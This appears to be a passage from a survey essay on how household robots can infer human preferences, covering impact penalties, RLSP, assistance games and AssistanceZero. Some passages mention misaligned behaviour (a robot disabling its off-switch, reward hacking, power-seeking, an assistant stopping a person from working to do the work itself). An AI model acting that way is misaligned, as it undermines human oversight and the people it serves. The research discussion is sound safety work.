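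Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. This matters more for a robot with greater abilities than its owner. Mending the leaking roof that Alice couldn't reach costs 1, and a sound roof is worth either 0 or 3 to her with equal probability. Mending gains 0.5 on average but loses 1 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case leaves the leak. A robot that instead subtracts some number of standard deviations from the average gain mends the roof only if that number is below a third. The robot would still make more of what Alice already makes, like the 90 staples, but it would hardly ever do anything for her that she couldn't do at all.

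The robot can't learn how cautious to be by observing the house. It could ask the human, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that its method for correcting a faulty proxy reward with feedback outperformed other repair methods in a safety gridworld. Caution can't help if the true reward isn't among the robot's hypotheses. For example, if the features were only the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no set of weights would come close to what the designer wants.

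### Penalties for lost options

An impact penalty requires no estimate of what Alice wants. It discourages the robot from closing off possibilities, on the assumption that she may need some of them. Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed, starts from how easily the robot can get from a state x to a state y:

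R(x; y) = expected value of γ^N, using the best policy for getting there

where N is the number of steps it takes. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b, meaning the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

Breaking one vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred makes many more states unreachable. A simpler rule that only rewards the robot for being able to return to its starting state can't distinguish between the two. Once the robot has cracked an egg for an omelette, it can't return to that state, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid further damage to the kitchen.

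Choosing a baseline is difficult. If the robot compares the world with its starting state, it may take a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may take a vase off the belt to earn a reward for saving it, then put it back and let it break. When Krakovna and colleagues later revised their paper, they avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. In 2020 they found a problem with this baseline too. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the robot has no reason to close the door. They now recommend comparing with what would have happened had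 the robot never acted, although their earlier paper showed that this can lead the robot to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the one-step comparison and replaced reachable states with achievable rewards. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary rewards and compares how much of each it could earn after an action with how much it could earn after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total the robot could earn after doing nothing and multiplied by a weight λ. The auxiliary rewards can be random, because an action that spoils one goal usually spoils many others. Five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effects in the paper's gridworlds, but with λ above 1 the robot never finished its task by reaching the goal.

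This penalty also applies when the robot gains options. Turner and colleagues chose this so that a robot would have no incentive to disable its off-switch, since doing so would increase the reward it could get. The full version of their method passed all five of their tests. Relative reachability failed two, but they expect it would have passed those if it had used the same baseline and absolute differences.

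Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reward the robot for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. They use a baseline policy to exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. The exact version of the method computes the future values in full and ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, while the learned version estimates them with a neural network.

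| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in a corner | Side effects in a three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

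In a world of only a few squares, the learned version still breaks a vase in about one episode in eight. A house has far more states, so the robot would have to estimate their values from much less experience of each.

These penalties protect the far-away vase, but they also discourage changes that Alice would welcome, as in the hard battery test. They have another weakness when the robot and the human differ in capabilities, because they measure the options that the robot loses. Suppose the robot pushes Alice's cup under the sofa, and consider only two states, cup on the table and cup under the sofa, with γ = 0.9. The robot has a thin arm and can get the cup back in two steps, so the relative reachability penalty is (1 − 0.9²)/2, or about 0.10. Alice would need 20 steps to shift the sofa, so the penalty would be 0.44 if it were computed with her abilities. The penalty can also be too high.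 If the robot knocks a book off a shelf it can't reach, it incurs the full penalty of 0.5, although Alice could put the book back in a moment.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts a side effect as reversible if anyone can undo it. Its example is a mark on a wall, which the robot may need someone else to paint over. A household robot could apply this idea by computing its penalty from what Alice could still do afterwards, alone or with help. It would then need a model of her abilities, as RLSP does.

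Attainable utility preservation also depends on the robot's abilities because it divides its penalty by the total the robot could achieve. Suppose breaking a vase changes the auxiliary totals by 2, the robot could earn 10 by doing nothing, and λ is 0.67. The penalty is 0.13, so the robot won't break the vase to take a shortcut worth 0.1. If new abilities unrelated to vases raise the 10 to 20, the penalty falls to 0.07 and the robot breaks the vase. Anyone who upgraded the robot would have to tune λ again.

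Later work has changed parts of this design. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation scales to more complex environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only losses, compared with doing nothing at each step. The robot may therefore gain options freely, but the penalty no longer protects its off-switch. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight on a similar penalty during use, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after safe ones, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target. This is more useful for limiting frequent small mistakes than for preventing a single irreversible one, such as breaking Alice's only vase.

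RLSP and the penalties fail in different tests, so it may make sense to combine them. The robot could compare its distribution over each feature's weight before and after seeing the room. If the distribution shifted noticeably, the robot could follow the inferred reward for that feature, and otherwise it could apply a penalty. In the battery world, the distribution for a running train would have shifted, so the robot would supply the battery. The distribution for the far-away vase would hardly have changed, so the penalty would apply.

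### Staying where people have been

A robot can also avoid untested states by keeping to those that people have already been in. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) formalizes this idea. It assumes a certain correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states that a reference policy visits, and optimizes for the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. If the reference is Alice's own policy, the robot automatically treats states she rarely visits as risky. Suppose the true reward has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over her daily life. A state that she is in 1% of the time can't be worth less than about −10, because a lower value would by itself push the variance above 1. A state she is in 0.01% of the time could be worth −100, and a state she has never been in has no lower limit.

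A robot that sees only s_0 has no record of Alice's daily life, but RLSP's forward pass provides a substitute by computing how likely she was to be in each state at each step. The robot could add up these probabilities across steps and avoid states with a very low total. It would have to ignore the parts of the state that describe its own body, since Alice had no robot before it arrived.

The lava tests provide some evidence for this. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because its choices can change when every option's features shift by the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the robot did best when it compared each path with the average features of the training environment, which makes familiar behaviour its default. They suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training map that a familiar path usually existed. A robot with new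 abilities may have no familiar way to do a job that Alice could never do.

Restricting the robot to states Alice has been in still allows states she disliked. If she broke a vase last year and lived with the pieces for a day, a broken vase counts as familiar. But the restriction permits some useful work that worst-case planning forbids. If her roof was sound when she moved in, the robot may mend it, even though she could never have climbed up there, because the repair returns the house to a state she has lived in. The robot may not add a skylight, even if she would like one, because she has never lived in the house with one.

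## Combining inferred preferences with instructions, and whose effort counts

A robot that acts only on what it inferred from Alice's room will usually leave the room as it is, because the observed state tends to score highest under the inferred reward. In his dissertation, Shah calls this a status quo bias. Shah and Krasheninnikov think the bias is partly justified, because most ways of changing a well-kept room make it worse. But Alice presumably switched the robot on because she wants something changed. So Premise 4, that a robot optimising the inferred reward does what she wants, fails unless the robot also learns which changes she wants.

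The bias matters most for work that Alice can't do herself, which is where the robot could help most. RLSP can infer a task that she has begun, such as picking apples, but she can't have begun to mend the roof if she is unable to do it. The robot will learn that she wants it mended only if she tells it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general reason to combine instructions with inferred preferences. It proves that two kinds of evidence together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone, provided each settles something that the other leaves open.

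### Adding the instruction to the inferred reward

Shah and colleagues combined the two sources by adding them:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here θ_Alice holds the weights inferred from the room, θ_spec holds the weights of the specified reward, and λ sets how much the instruction counts.

Suppose Alice has been too busy to tidy her room and asks the robot to do it before her guests arrive. RLSP gives a broken vase a weight of −1.6 and each piece of clothing on the floor +0.5, because she left the clothes there when she could apparently have picked them up. The instruction gives each piece −1, multiplied by λ, so picking one up is worth λ − 0.5 and the robot tidies only if λ is above 0.5. If knocking over the vase saves enough time to pick up two more pieces, the robot will break it when 2(λ − 0.5) exceeds 1.6, or λ is above 1.3. A robot that works twice as fast could pick up four more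 pieces in the time saved, so it will break the vase at any λ above 0.9, including λ = 1, where the slower robot would tidy without breaking it.

Shah and colleagues try a Bayesian alternative in an appendix to the RLSP paper. They centre the Gaussian prior on the specified reward instead of on zero, run RLSP, and use the result as the final reward. They admit that this prior describes Alice badly. It implies that her preferences probably resemble her instruction, but she gives an instruction because she wants to change a state she has already optimised, so the two will differ in predictable ways. However, centring the prior elsewhere could leave the robot with no reason to do what she asked.

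They compared the methods in the vase, train and battery worlds by varying the prior's standard deviation. In the additive method, a larger standard deviation lets the inferred weights grow, which works like a smaller λ. In the five-trip example, raising it from 1 to 2 moves the weight on broken vases from about −1.6 to about −2.2. The two methods performed similarly, with some evidence that the additive method was slightly more robust. The additive method also works when the two rewards use different features.

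In the messy room, the robot should rely on the instruction for the clothes and on the state of the room for the vase. Neither method can do this, because each has only one setting for the whole reward. A better model of Alice would remove some of the conflict. If the robot knew that she had been out every evening, the clothes would be weak evidence of what she wants, like the leak she could fix only by paying a roofer. Their weight would shrink towards zero, and the robot would tidy the room even with a small λ.

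Adding the rewards could also make the robot perform a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set. For example, it might stop to pick apples when Alice has sent it to the purple door.

### What Alice was doing and what she wanted left alone

Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into a task part, such as "go to the black door", and a frame part, such as "don't break vases". The robot would then discard the task part and optimise

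θ_frame + λ · θ_spec

Observing one person doing one task gives no way to separate task preferences from frame preferences. They propose using several people who have different tasks but share their frame preferences. If Alice walks to the black door, her housemate walks to the purple one, and both avoid the vase, the weights on the doors differ between them while the weight on broken vases stays the same. One person whose tasks change over time would provide similar evidence. More varied tasks would also help with the far-away vase, because someone would probably walk past it.

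The split relies on people sharing frame preferences but not tasks, which isn't always true. Everyone in a house may wash the dishes, while only one person may mind an open window. People also share physical limits. If nobody in the house can reach the top shelf, it will be empty whatever their tasks are, and a robot that assumes they could have used it may infer a frame preference for keeping it empty. The messy room is still a problem too, because leaving clothes on the floor is nobody's task, so a preference for the mess would end up in the frame part.

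RLSP models only one person. Suppose Alice keeps opening a window and her housemate keeps shutting it. The robot will find the window however the last person left it, and will attribute its position to the preferences of a single imaginary occupant. Modelling two people would explain the position better but wouldn't determine how the robot should leave the window. If the robot knew both people's preferences, it could maximise a fixed weighted sum of them, but somebody would have to choose the weights. As long as both weights are positive, no other outcome would be better for one person without being worse for the other.

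### When two estimates of one person conflict

Alice's instruction and her room are evidence about the same person, so if they conflict strongly, the robot has probably misread at least one of them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study this problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

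The usual way to combine evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, but this works badly here. Suppose one method gives toast a probability of 98%, cake 0.01% and pasta 1.99%, and another gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. If all three foods were equally likely beforehand, multiplying and rescaling gives pasta 67%, although both methods gave it only 1.99%.

Adding the rewards fails in a different way. Suppose a robot must choose a flight for Alice from four options: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. She has asked for the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. Her past bookings suggest the reverse, −9 and −1. The sum weights both at −10, so the robot books the five-hour flight without asking. She might have wanted any of the four, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the robot should remain unsure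 and check with her.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a distribution over rewards. To draw one reward from it, the robot does the following:

1. Pick a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each with probability b of coming from a planner that follows one input reward and otherwise from a planner that follows the other.
3. Use maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

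Following any reward drawn this way provably earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs. The proof assumes the same dynamics throughout, so to keep the guarantee, the robot would have to simulate the trajectories with its own capabilities.

MIRD and six other methods were tested in a small kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step is reversible. In one test, the kitchen contained a cake. RLSP gave cakes a weight of about 0.1 and everything else a weight near zero, and a hand-written reward also favoured cake. Six of the seven methods made another cake. The exception treated both rewards as noisy measurements of the true reward, so it allowed that Alice might dislike cake.

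In another test, one reward gave the most weight to cake, the other gave the most to toast, and both gave pasta a smaller positive weight. Neither reward would lead a robot to make pasta, so a robot using MIRD makes dough, which suits both cake and toast. A variant called MIRD-IF also includes every reward formed by taking each feature's weight from one of the two original rewards. One of these gives weight only to pasta, so a robot using MIRD-IF saves the flour. The researchers see a trade-off between the two methods, since the more a robot relies on what the original rewards agree on, the less protection it has if both are wrong. MIRD-IF seems safer for a robot with new abilities, because its distribution is more likely to contain the true reward.

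The planner in these tests avoids a weakness of the impact penalties, which count against a whole plan if any step in it is irreversible. It scores each action as

Q(s, a) − μ · average over r of max(Q_r(s, do nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

where r runs over the possible rewards, Q_r is the value of an action under r, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the robot chooses an action, so the robot can start a plan and pause just before the step that would rule out something Alice may want. If it can't tell whether she wants cake or toast, it should make the dough and then stop, which would be a good moment to ask her.

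### Doing the work and using the result

Once the robot knows what Alice wants changed, it must still determine which of her limits to respect. Some of her limits affect the room because she does the work, and others because she uses the result. When the robot takes over the work, only the limits on how she uses the result still matter.

| Alice's limit | What the robot sees | When the robot takes over the work |
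|---|---|---|
| She can't climb onto the roof | A leak | No longer matters |
| She has no time to tidy | Clothes on the floor | No longer matters |
| Her grip is weak | Jar lids only lightly closed | Still matters if she opens the jars |
| Her shoulder hurts when she lifts | Cups on the low shelf | Still matters if she fetches the cups |
| She can't read small print | Spices in a fixed order | Still matters if she cooks |

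A robot that ignores the lower rows could do its own work very well but still leave Alice worse off. For example, it might close every jar tightly enough to keep the contents fresh for a year, but too tightly for her to open.

In the cup example, the robot should use the high shelf if it stores and fetches the cups and reward B is right. If Alice fetches the cups herself, the strain counts again and reward B favours the low shelf by 2, however high the robot can reach. Suppose the robot does a fraction p of the fetching. Under reward B, a cup on the high shelf is then worth

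1 − 3 · (1 − p)

and a cup on the low shelf is worth 0. The high shelf is better only if the robot does more than two thirds of the fetching. If it is charging or out of order one time in three, it gains nothing by using the high shelf.

More generally, the net value of a result x to Alice is the benefit she gets from x, minus the burden on her of bringing it about, minus the effort she expects to spend using it. When the robot does the work, only the middle term changes, becoming the burden that the robot's work places on her, such as paying for electricity, putting up with noise or waiting. Since the robot's aim is for Alice to get what she values, its own effort matters only as far as it burdens her.

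Alice's room often won't show whether she was trying to save effort when putting things away or when using them later. Cups on the low shelf fit both explanations. Other people's work can help to show which is right. If her housemate puts the shopping away and Alice later moves the jars down, storing them had taken her no effort, so she probably dislikes having to fetch them from high up. Alice also values some work for its own sake. A half-finished jigsaw on the table suggests that she wants it finished, but she probably doesn't want a robot to do it for her, even if it would be much faster.

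### Assistance games

An assistance game represents the person's work, the robot's work and the robot's uncertainty in one model. One example is the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the human and the robot have separate action sets but share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and only the human knows θ. Because the reward can depend on who does what, a designer can penalize Alice's lifting but not the robot's.

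Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach, and what she should demonstrate depends on what the robot can make. In the staples example, a human with θ = 0.4 made one of each, and the robot then made 50 of each, for a total value of 51. If she makes two staples instead, the robot makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 55.2 to her. She should make one of each only if θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, a much narrower range than the robot had assumed (a third to two thirds).

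Ordinary IRL assumes that a person acts as if no robot were watching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way to teach the robot. In their navigation example, a person who heads straight for the best place shows the robot little beyond where that place is, while one who visits both good places gives it a better estimate of the reward. They warn designers to expect people to teach in this way. If Alice knows the robot is coming, she might set one place at the table as a model for the rest, and RLSP would wrongly infer that she wants only one place set.

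Shah's dissertation uses a model of this kind, in which the robot must maximise a reward that only the human knows. Learning from the state then emerges because it helps the robot do this, and it can give the robot a prior to update as it interacts with the human. An instruction is further evidence about the same θ, so the robot no longer has to weigh the inferred reward against the instruction as a separate objective.

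In the messy room, suppose the clothes on the floor favour "she doesn't mind the mess" by 1.3 to 1. She would ask the robot to tidy with probability 0.9 if she minds and 0.05 if she doesn't. Her request therefore favours "she minds" by 18 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence together favour "she minds" by about 14 to 1, so the robot tidies. Its belief about the vase doesn't change, because the request was equally likely whether or not she values the vase. The robot doesn't need λ, but it does need a model of when people ask for things.

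The robot should ask Alice a question when the likely improvement in what it does outweighs the burden on her. If it stores and fetches the cups and thinks rewards A and B equally likely, it will use the low shelf. Half the time that is a mistake that leaves her worse off by 1, so the robot should ask if the burden of answering is less than 0.5. If she fetches the cups herself, the low shelf is better under both rewards and the robot shouldn't ask. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could also ask when it is confident about a feature but its estimate conflicts with the specified reward.

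The robot has to act before it has asked about everything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake.

### The cost of solving the game

An assistance game is hard to solve because the robot has to plan over what it might come to believe as well as what might happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. The resulting problem is exponentially easier than a general one in which two agents hold private information, but it can still be far too hard to solve exactly.

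For years, researchers solved such games only in very small worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft, without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person wanted. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. It had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, and since most early guesses were wrong, it learned to place almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and plans with those predictions.

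When working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house. With its help, the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%, and the human's building actions fell from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

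These results answer much of the objection about cost, but they don't test a robot with different abilities, since both players place and break blocks in the same way. The reward for a correct block is also the same whoever places it, so it doesn't directly penalize the person's effort. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from working so it could do the work itself.

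*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game played over many rounds. In each round the human acts on a preference, which may have changed since the last round. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds with one of its own. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper's efficient algorithms avoid searching through them all, and eventually earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

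The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, so an assistant may do much better in an ordinary house. But each round's reward depends only on that round's preference and actions, so the model doesn't represent a room that Alice shaped earlier or the effort of using what the robot leaves behind. The assistant also has to observe the reward after every round, and in a house Alice would probably have to provide it by rating the robot's work.

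### A wrong model of the human

A robot that solves the game using an inaccurate model of the human may still serve the real person badly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. One used reinforcement learning with added randomness to approximate a Boltzmann-rational builder, which is how RLSP models Alice. It was the worst of the eight at predicting what real people did, and it finished 99% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the participants. Models that imitated recorded players predicted much better but built too slowly, so the researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning. It needed only 18 recorded sessions from five people, with a human assistant present in half of the sessions. A real house involves far more kinds of activity than placing blocks, so a model for a household robot may need more data.

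A robot can also misjudge whether the person is trying to tell it something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. For shape X, the next block must go at the side. For shape Y, it can go at the side or on top. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that someone who wants Y picks either place half the time. If b is its initial probability for X, then after seeing a block at the side, even from a perfectly rational person, its probability for X is at most

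2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the limit is 0.4, so the robot still expects Y and builds it. The person can't prevent this, because placing the block on top would make Y certain.

Their proposed robot assumes that the person is teaching. It reasons that someone who wanted Y would show it by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean X. They prove that, for a class of games in which each goal has a distinguishing action of this kind, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives an optimal solution to the whole game with little computation.

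One objection is that the person may not be teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not the model is accurate, the robot responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome. That is a good reply, but less so if she can't learn how the robot interprets her actions. Suppose b is 0.25 and correct. The ordinary robot always builds Y and is wrong 25% of the time. The robot that assumes teaching is never wrong with people who teach. With people who don't, it mistakes half of those who want Y for people who want X, so it is wrong 37.5% of the time. It does better overall than the ordinary robot only if more than a third of people teach.

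It would usually be a mistake to assume that Alice's room was meant to teach the robot, because she arranged it for herself before the robot arrived. But if the robot moves her cups to the high shelf and she puts one back, she may well expect it to notice and move the rest back too.
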